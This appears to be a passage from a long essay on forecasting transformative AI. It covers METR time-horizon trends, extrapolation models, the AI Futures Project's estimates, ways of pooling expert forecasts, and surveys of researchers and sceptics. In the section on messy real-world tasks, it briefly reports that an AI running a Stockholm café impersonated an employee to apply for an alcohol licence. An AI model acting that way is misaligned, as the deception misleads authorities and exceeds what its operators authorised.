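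Two reanalyses have tested how much the time-horizon trend depends on METR's methods. In one, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the recent pace, that would move a forecast by only about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test the more serious possibility that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time.

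Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

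### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Growth that levels off often follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic. The formulas for exponential and logistic growth are

Exponential: y(t) = A · e^(rt)

Logistic: y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the date when y reaches half the ceiling), and r is the early growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the second term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the logistic formula is approximately the exponential A · e^(rt), where A = L · e^(−rm). Early data can be used to estimate A, but a low ceiling with an early midpoint can give the same A as a high ceiling with a late one.

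The gap between the two curves, as a share of the exponential, equals the current value divided by the ceiling (y/L). Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours and can never exceed 160, about a month of full-time work. It would then be only 10% below the exponential curve and doubling every 145 days instead of every 131. Nobody could detect this, since METR's first estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had an uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days. Fourteen months later, the exponential forecast would be 160 hours and the real horizon 80. After another fourteen months, the forecast would be 1,440 hours and the real horizon 144.

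METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its data: growth shows no sign of slowing, and small differences in early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason weakens the first, because if early data can't locate a ceiling, the lack of a slowdown so far is poor evidence that no ceiling is near.

Whether progress appears to level off also depends on the scale. A benchmark score has to level off as it approaches 100%, while a time horizon can grow without limit, so the same progress can look like saturation on one chart and exponential growth on another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". Settling this would require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and AI ability has no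 such scale.

A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore needs a reason other than the shape of the curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over only while that spending is a small share of its budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November. Even assuming this slowdown, the post's median forecast for AGI was about three years away.

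### How long does an unexplained trend last?

When nobody knows why a trend exists or what will end it, a forecaster can apply the reasoning of Laplace's rule to the end of the trend instead of the arrival of AGI. If the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's lifetime, a trend that has lasted n years has an n/(n + m) chance of lasting at least m more. The physicist Richard Gott popularized a version of this rule in 1993.

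Time horizons have been growing exponentially for about eight years, which gives the trend a 62% chance of lasting another five. The faster pace, a doubling about every four months, dates only from mid-2024. If we treat it as a separate trend and count from then, its chance of lasting five more years is 33%.

The rule also ignores everything people do know about a trend. In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year. Over the previous five and a half months it had grown at a rate that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. Wiblin calculates that if this growth continued, Anthropic's revenue would match the world's current GDP in early 2028, about 21 months later. The rule gives the trend a 21% chance of lasting until then, which is clearly too high.

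The present is also not a random point in a trend's lifetime, because people pay attention to trends that have been unusually fast, and some of that speed is often temporary. People also know some of the causes of AI progress. Growth in spending and computing power has to slow, which counts against the trend continuing, while AI's growing contribution to AI research may keep it going. The rule gives a starting estimate, which should be adjusted for these facts.

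### What a lasting trend adds to the forecast

The chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 can be split in two:

P(by 2036) = P(trend lasts) × P(transformative if it lasts) + P(trend breaks) × P(transformative anyway)

Here, the trend "lasts" if AI keeps improving until the end of 2031 at least as fast as it has since mid-2024. The inputs below are illustrative, except for the cautious forecaster's probability that the trend lasts, which comes from the rule of thumb.

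| | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| The trend lasts | 33% | 60% |
| Transformative AI by 2036 if it lasts | 30% | 75% |
| Transformative AI by 2036 if it breaks | 3% | 15% |
| **Transformative AI by 2036** | **12%** | **51%** |

The cautious forecaster thinks that the trend will probably break, and that even if it lasts, AI will probably not be transformative by 2036. These estimates still imply a probability above 10% that AI will be transformative by then, and five sixths of that probability comes from the case where the trend lasts. To get below 10% without changing the other two inputs, the forecaster would have to give transformative AI less than a 24% chance if the trend lasts.

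If the AI time horizon on METR's tasks starts at 16 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it would reach about 125 years of full-time work by the end of 2031. If growth fell back to the average pace since 2019, it would still reach about five years. A trend can break without progress stopping, so if time horizons mean what they appear to mean, someone who expects a return to the older pace should probably give transformative AI more than a 3% chance even if the current trend breaks. The best defence of a lower estimate is that a 125-year horizon on METR's tasks might not be enough to transform anything.

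### Extrapolating to the automated coder

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how far the trends must continue. Its model works much like the crossing model, with the automated coder as the target. The project based the compute requirement on time horizons alone until August 2026, when it added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the methods.

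The group prefers the method based on programmers' speed. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies work twice as fast, that this excess was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in about May 2028. The full model adds effects such as changes in the growth of computing power.

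The weakest input is the current speed-up. Anthropic's employees reported that their speed-up had risen from a factor of 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study of software developers found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true figure in August was 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months, or the spring of 2030. Even a very large error in the starting point therefore shifts the date by only about two years, if the doubling time is right.

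The revenue method relies on a past pattern in which the leading company's revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess what revenue would be when the automated coder arrives. Because they expect growth to slow, they assume revenue is rising five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been rising tenfold. Revenue also depends on prices and on the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it is a rough guide to AI ability.

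Time horizons are easier to measure, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much that estimate depends on judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. He lowered this to one year after being impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a four-month doubling time, a threefold change in the required horizon shifts the forecast by about six months.

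### Faster than exponential growth

The time-horizon method depends heavily on another assumption, that each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. Lifland gives two arguments for it in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. First, an AI better than people at every task will succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon will be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Second, each further increase in task length seems to require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may take many new skills, but an AI that can do a hundred-year project already knows how to plan and correct its mistakes, and needs to learn little more for a 500-year project.

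If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took, infinitely many doublings take a total of T/(1 − q) months. With T = 4 and q = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and assumes that effective compute keeps growing steadily.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 1% less time | Each takes 10% less time |
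|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 7.0 | 28 months | 27 months | 21 months |
| 100 years of work | 13.6 | 54 months | 51 months | 31 months |
| Infinite | – | Never | 33 years | 40 months |

A 1% reduction hardly changes the date. With a 10% reduction, raising the requirement from one year to 100 years delays the date by less than a year, so the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

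The model published with *AI 2027* gave 45% weight to a curve that reaches an infinite horizon at a fixed date, 45% to ordinary exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised it in detail. The curve reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it started, so the measured horizon had little influence on the result. Titotal also argued that the case for the curve was weak and that it fitted the historical data badly. METR's comparison gives some support to the last point, since an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

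Lifland accepts that the method's two biggest weaknesses are choosing the curve and not knowing what horizon is needed. But he has become more confident that growth will be faster than exponential, and in the newer model he puts the probability of that at about 90%. He gives past data little weight because his argument is about what has to happen eventually. He may well be right, but we can infer little from it about the next ten years. If the horizon must become infinite at some point, the curve has to bend upward before then, but it could start bending in 2027 or in 2050.

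The speed-up method largely avoids the problem, because the excess over 1 only has to grow about 19-fold. The extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues published in November don't need the assumption either. One linearly extends the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research and reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another exponentially extends employees' reports of how much AI adds to their work and reaches it in mid-2028. These are short extrapolations from a few months of evidence about one company, some of it self-reported. They were also partly a response to an earlier forecast that had been too slow. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's estimate.

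### Measured tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a computer can check the result, and nobody needs to know the history of the project. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The people whose times METR records are also new to the code. Wiblin suggests that someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, horizons would be a tenth as long, which would delay a forecast by 14 months at the recent pace.

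AI does better on tidy work than messy work partly because of how it is trained. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly, as it can in programming and mathematics. In Ord's contrasting example, an AI learning to run a café by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI in charge of real businesses, had an AI manage a café in Stockholm. The café opened with $18,000 in the bank and had $2,000 left two months later, though most new cafés fail under human managers too. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. In AA-Briefcase, a test of month-long office projects with thousands of untidy files, the best model completed everything required in only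 about 3% of cases.

Results on better-defined office work are very different. OpenAI's GDPval test covers specific tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026 graders preferred the professional's answer to the leading model's less than 5% of the time, although by then the graders were also AI systems. Ord says that AI has gone from poor to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, and that nobody knows whether there is one more level of ability to master or ten, so he would not take this result as a sign that AI has nearly finished learning to do office work.

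The usual reply is that AI is improving at messy work too, only from a lower level. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. The strength of this reply depends on how fast AI is improving at messy work. If the horizon on tidy tasks is 16 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every 131 days, it would reach a year of work in mid-2029. A horizon for messy work that is a hundred times shorter but doubles equally fast would get there in late 2031, well within the decade. If it also took twice as long to double, it would not get there until autumn 2036.

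Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI. Models are clearly getting better at messy work, moving from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", but no test shows whether the gap between their performance on messy and tidy tasks is narrowing or widening.

### Is AI research mostly hill-climbing?

AI might become transformative without being good at tasks like running cafés, because if it could do AI research, it might help solve the remaining problems itself. Ord thinks that people who expect this often assume, without noticing, that AI research is like programming and that progress comes from hill-climbing, which means making many small changes and keeping those that help. Current models may be able to hill-climb, but researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and occasionally someone has an idea that changes the whole field, such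 as building AI from networks of simple units. Ord allows that hill-climbing may be enough without more such ideas, and that growth could then be explosive.

Ord compares this to mathematics. Until the 20th century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over that work, and software later took over much of the algebra, but mathematicians moved on to harder parts of the job. Automating proofs might have the same effect, leaving mathematicians to choose questions and invent new theories. If AI research is similar, automating the programming will make the remaining human work more important.

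Anthropic has tested models on some of that remaining work. It took cases in which its researchers believed they had gone in the wrong direction and checked whether Claude Mythos, one of its most capable models, would have chosen a better one. According to Wiblin, it would have done so 64% of the time. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI proposed something better only 20% of the time. In both sets of cases, AI systems judged which direction was better. The results suggest that models have some ability to judge research directions, but choosing between directions within an existing project is not the kind of creativity that Ord has in mind.

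METR's report on Anthropic is stronger evidence against Ord's view because it concerns the pace of progress as a whole. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If AI could only write code, and code were a small part of research, progress should not have sped up this much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration builds on itself, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

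Research has had huge gains in productivity before without speeding up. One AI researcher told Wiblin that doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, mostly because of shared software. That is a gain of several hundredfold on some tasks, but the field needed such gains just to keep its pace because the problems kept getting harder. Anthropic's growth from tens of researchers to thousands did not dramatically speed up its work either.

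In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the METR report made him much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that a runaway acceleration would follow. The report rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent extra research labour from helping. But the shortage could still become serious later, and some algorithms may only work, or only be discovered, at larger scales of training.

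Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then grew more doubtful about what people were inferring from them. He thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, in which case progress would slow when growth in the chip supply slows. He also argues that evidence about AI research is not evidence about other fields, because an AI that is superhuman at improving AI might still lack the data to learn law, management or laboratory science. METR's report does not address this possibility. A forecaster persuaded by this second argument can accept a high chance of automated AI research by 2028 and still give a much lower chance of transformative AI by 2036.

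## Combining experts and models that disagree

Forecasters who have read much the same evidence still give dates decades apart. A reader who can't tell which of them is right can combine their forecasts, and the result is usually broad even when each forecast is narrow.

Suppose one expert expects transformative AI around the end of 2032, another around the end of 2045 and another around the end of 2070. Each expert's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 5 years. If we average their probabilities year by year, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 16.5 years. Its variance (the standard deviation squared) is the average of the experts' variances (25) plus the variance of their central dates (249). About nine tenths of the variance therefore comes from disagreement between the experts.

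The pooled forecast also has an early tail. It gives a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2036, which reflects the reader's doubt about which expert to believe. No expert in the group gives a figure close to that. The one who favours 2032 gives 79%, the one who favours 2045 gives 4%, and the one who favours 2070 gives practically zero.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

There is more than one way to average, and the choice can halve the answer. Take three experts who put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 at 60%, 15% and 1%. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 25%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

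o = p / (1 − p)

Pooled odds = (o₁ · o₂ · o₃)^(1/3)

The experts' odds are 1.5, 0.176 and 0.0101. Their product is 0.00267 and its cube root is 0.139, which converts back to a probability of 0.139/1.139, or about 12%.

The table keeps the forecasts of 60% and 15% and makes the sceptic more and more certain.

| The sceptic's forecast | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
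| 1% | 25% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 6% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 25% | 3% | 15% |

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the arithmetic mean ignores the information in extreme forecasts. If one forecast drops a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean hardly moves. The geometric mean moves a lot, but Adamczewski thinks it is advisable only if one takes extreme forecasts at face value, and the people who make them may be overconfident.

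The arithmetic mean is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the experts is right about AI progress but doesn't know which. If each of the three is equally likely to be right, the probability of arrival is the average of 60%, 15% and 1%, or about 25%. This rule also gives consistent answers when we divide up the decade. Suppose one expert gives 30% to each half of the decade and another gives 5% to each half. Averaging their probabilities gives 35% for the decade, whether we pool each half and add the results or pool the whole decade. The geometric mean of odds gives 26% if we pool the halves and add them, and 29% if we pool the whole decade.

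The geometric mean has a different advantage, which matters when experts expect to keep learning. If a new finding doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, so the result is the same whether the experts pool their forecasts before or after they hear the news. The order matters with the arithmetic mean. In the example of 60%, 15% and 1%, doubling each expert's odds and then averaging the probabilities gives 34%, while averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 40%. The geometric mean also makes more sense if the sceptic's 1% rests on something the others haven't seen.

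For AI timelines the arithmetic mean seems easier to defend, because the disagreement seems to come more from rival views of how AI progresses than from different evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But a single high estimate can raise the arithmetic mean a lot. If one of three experts says 60%, the average is at least 20% whatever the others say, so anyone who uses it has to be careful about whom to include.

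The same arithmetic works for methods. Davidson's count of research effort gives AGI about a 5% chance over the next ten years. The crossing model gives 23% if growth in effective compute slows after 2030 and there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough. The confident version of the trend forecast gives 51%. Weighting the three at 50%, 30% and 20% gives 20%. To get below 10% while keeping the other two in the same proportion, a reader would have to give Davidson's method more than about 83% of the weight. That would be hard to justify, since the method leaves out the recent performance of AI systems by design and Davidson intended it as a starting point. But the crossing model and the trend forecast both assume that computing power keeps growing, so they could easily be wrong together, and their agreement shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence for early arrival.

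### What AI researchers said

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and averaged their probabilities. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (every task) by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of labour (every occupation) by 2037. The median dates were much later, 2047 and 2116. Interpolating gives a chance by the end of 2036 of about 30% for every task and just under 10% for every occupation. The researchers' probability for the decade was therefore high or low depending on which of two nearly equivalent questions they answered.

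The median date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. The median for full automation moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey in the series, from 2024, and its subtitle sums up the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

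The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the researchers named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combined both sets of answers, so the published date lies between the two.

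Researchers in the half with fixed years answered directly about the next ten, up to late 2033. Their raw answers need no curve fitting, and Adamczewski lists them:

| Chance within ten years of late 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 0% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Full automation of labour | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% |

In both rows the mean is well above the median because a minority of researchers gave high probabilities. At least half of those who answered the question about occupations gave a probability of zero.

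### How the processing shapes the tails

To combine such answers into one forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's three points and then averaged the curves. They used the gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable numbers, which can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when it couldn't fit all three, it tended to fit two and badly miss either the 10% point or the 90% point. In one of the worse fits, a researcher had given a 90% chance within 150 years and the curve gave 99.98%. In another, the curve's odds at the researcher's 10% date were wrong by a factor of 13. These errors are large and fall in the part of the forecast that matters here, but they mostly disappear in the average. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast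 hardly changed.

The pooling rule has a much larger effect. In early years the median probability is always lower than the mean, and in later years it overtakes it. Taking the median therefore thins out both tails. Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median and also merges the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast:

| Version of the 2023 results | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
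|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski recalculated the published date of 2116 for every occupation as 2110.) If the merged forecast rose in a straight line from the survey date to 20% in 2048, it would reach about 10% by the end of 2036. The true figure is probably lower, since the median answers about the first ten years were 10% and 0%. Part of the drop comes from including occupations and part from using the median.

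Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. Its appeal is convenience, because unlike the mean, it gives the same curve whether we combine the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Averaging the researchers' years doesn't work, because a few people named such enormous numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years. The geometric mean of odds also fails on this data because, in almost every year, some of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they pull the pooled forecast to the same extreme.

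One way around this is to limit how extreme any forecast can be before pooling the odds. Adamczewski tried several limits and found that the published averages resembled the geometric mean of odds with probabilities below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. The match is informal, and it can't hold for full automation in the early years, where the published average is below 10%. Still, it shows how little weight the published method gives to confident sceptics. A forecaster who cites the 30% for 2036 as the view of the field is in effect treating answers of 1% as if they were higher.

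Because the researchers disagree, a pooled figure may also match hardly anyone's view. Their probabilities for full automation by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. In the merged forecast, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% by 2048. Adamczewski recommends publishing that range alongside the pooled curve.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a more recent forecast. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with top records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

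LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen if it did.

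The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it arrives by then, their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% to account for this gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

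Multiplying medians is a shortcut that can give the wrong answer. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 40%, 10% and 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But multiplying each panelist's own two numbers gives forecasts for 2039 of 38%, 8% and 12.5%, with a median of 12.5%. The shortcut is exact if the panelists surest of AGI also expect it soonest, which is plausible but not certain.

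A straight line from the survey date to the 2039 figure gives about a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. A log-normal curve through the 25% and 50% points gives about 13%. Either way, a panel whose median date for AGI is after 2050 gives it more than a 10% chance within the decade.

Another question in the same round was closer to transformative AI. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, those give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, compared with a little over 20% for AGI. Some of the gap may come from people who think AI could change the world without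 meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. Some probably arises because the Forecasting Research Institute published averages for the impact scale and medians for AGI.

For an earlier LEAP question, in 2025, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and each member predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability, since someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who was only guessing. The blogger titotal disputed the claim and persuaded the institute that it was an error, and the institute corrected the wording in its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

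Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described impressive machines, able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and that panelists had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower progress too. Neither problem affects the AGI forecast, because panelists give the probability of a majority there and can say so if they think AGI is far off. But that forecast dates AGI by when the panel recognises it, which may be some time after it exists.

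### Who counts as an expert

Other groups expect AGI much sooner. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. That was eight years away, compared with the roughly five years that Forethought reports. The difference may be because Metaculus has separate questions for weaker and stronger versions of AGI.

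In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated when AGI would arrive. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median answers were a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Nobody put the 50% date later than 2045.

| Group | Event | Date of forecast | Rough chance by the end of 2036 |
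|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | AI can do over 90% of jobs | February 2026 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | June 2025 | Over 50% |
| AI researchers, averaged | Every task | October 2023 | 30% |
| LEAP experts, median | AGI | April–May 2026 | 13–15% |
| AI researchers, averaged | Every occupation | October 2023 | Just under 10% |

The 2036 figures are interpolated and refer to different events, but their order still looks suspicious because the people with the strongest professional interest in AGI give the highest numbers. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to work on AI safety, and the summit's organisers invited people partly for their work on existential risk. One critic of the survey guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*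 also chose to take part, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

Surveys of AI researchers may also be unrepresentative. Only about 15% of the people invited to Grace's 2023 survey replied (*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, 2024), and researchers who weren't worried about AI may have been less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. When they expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, researchers from the added venues also gave similar answers to the rest. These checks suggest that the respondents were a reasonable mix of researchers, but they can't show whether, within each group, people who found the subject exciting were more likely to reply.

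Some evidence also suggests that choosing people less involved in AI wouldn't produce later dates. LEAP's superforecasters were chosen for their success at predicting geopolitical events, and their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the AI experts'. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey in which the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Excluding everyone with a stake in AI would therefore have removed some of the better forecasters.

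Selection can affect the average forecast even through characteristics with no obvious connection to knowledge of AI. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. The average could therefore shift if the field drew researchers from different universities, even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

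Counting how many forecasters agree exaggerates the evidence when they influence one another. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They work together and responded to the same METR estimate, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among several strangers. Sarma and colleagues see the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and computing models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods are less independent than this suggests, since Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and models first.

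A reader who suspects the safety leaders of bias can give them less weight. If their forecast for 2036 is 60% and the LEAP experts' is 14%, giving the leaders a tenth of the weight produces 19%, and giving them none leaves 14%. To get below 10% from these groups, the reader would have to rely on the researchers' answers about every occupation or on Adamczewski's merged median, both of which come from October 2023. The reader could instead decide that nearly all of these people share the same mistake, which averaging would not correct.

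## What sceptics' own dates imply

Readers who suspect that all these groups share one mistake might look instead at the people best known for doubting that AGI is near. Several of them have given dates, and some of those dates imply a substantial chance of AGI before the end of 2036.

One reason is that sceptics' timelines have shortened. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the earlier debate in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an essay from April 2025. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought human-level AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing. People with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30 years and thought it was too early to prepare. Toner recalls that Karnofsky's 2016 essay took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036. By 2025, according to Forethought's summary of her essay,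 many firm believers in long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to be the short view. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, reports that Toner's examples include several former sceptics who now think AGI could arrive within ten years.

Toner was describing people who follow AI closely. One reader of the essay objected that when someone recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the newest models, but thought people in technology might know too little physics. People who dismiss the question seldom publish a date, so published dates probably make sceptics as a whole look less sceptical than they are.

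### From a median to a probability

In 2025 Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, which is 19 years after the end of 2026. We can convert this median into a probability for 2036 with the log-normal formula once we choose a spread, σ, and two published forecasts provide realistic values. Cotra's 2020 forecast reached 10% after 11 years and 50% after 32. The 10% point of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below the centre, so the early half of her forecast has a σ of ln(32/11)/1.28, or about 0.8. Ord's forecast reaches 10% after 3 years and 50% after 12, which gives a σ of ln(12/3)/1.28, or about 1.1.

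With these spreads, Erdil's median implies

σ = 0.8: Φ(ln(10/19)/0.8) = Φ(−0.80) = 21%

σ = 1.1: Φ(ln(10/19)/1.1) = Φ(−0.58) = 28%

With a median of 2045, the probability of transformative AI within a decade falls below 10% only if σ is less than 0.5, which makes the 80% interval narrower than 2036 to 2062. That range is about half as wide as the narrowest interval in Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts.

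Erdil's reasoning also allows for an early date. He sees no trend that leads to full automation within a few years. Extrapolating AI's effect on the economy gives about a decade, but he forecasts 20 years because he expects the trends to slow. If they don't slow, AI automates remote work in about 2035, so the chance of this happening before 2037 is more than half in that case. Ord notes that Erdil's forecast has moved earlier since 2023.

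The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a much milder sceptic. In 2025 he gave 2032 as his median date for AI that can learn any white-collar job by doing it, as easily and quickly as a person does. A 2032 median implies a 74% chance by the end of 2036 with the narrower spread and 68% with the wider one. Patel's doubts were about the next two or three years. He reproduced a broad illustrative curve by Benjamin Todd and said that it more or less matched his own uncertainty.

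With spreads like these, a forecaster who gives transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 must have a median later than 2054 if σ is 0.8, or later than 2067 if σ is 1.1. Few of the well-known sceptics have named a date that late.

### What "a decade" means

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that current AI agents were nowhere near it. If he meant that his median was October 2035, he gives AGI about a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, though newspapers and blogs treated his remarks as a blow to people who expect AGI soon.

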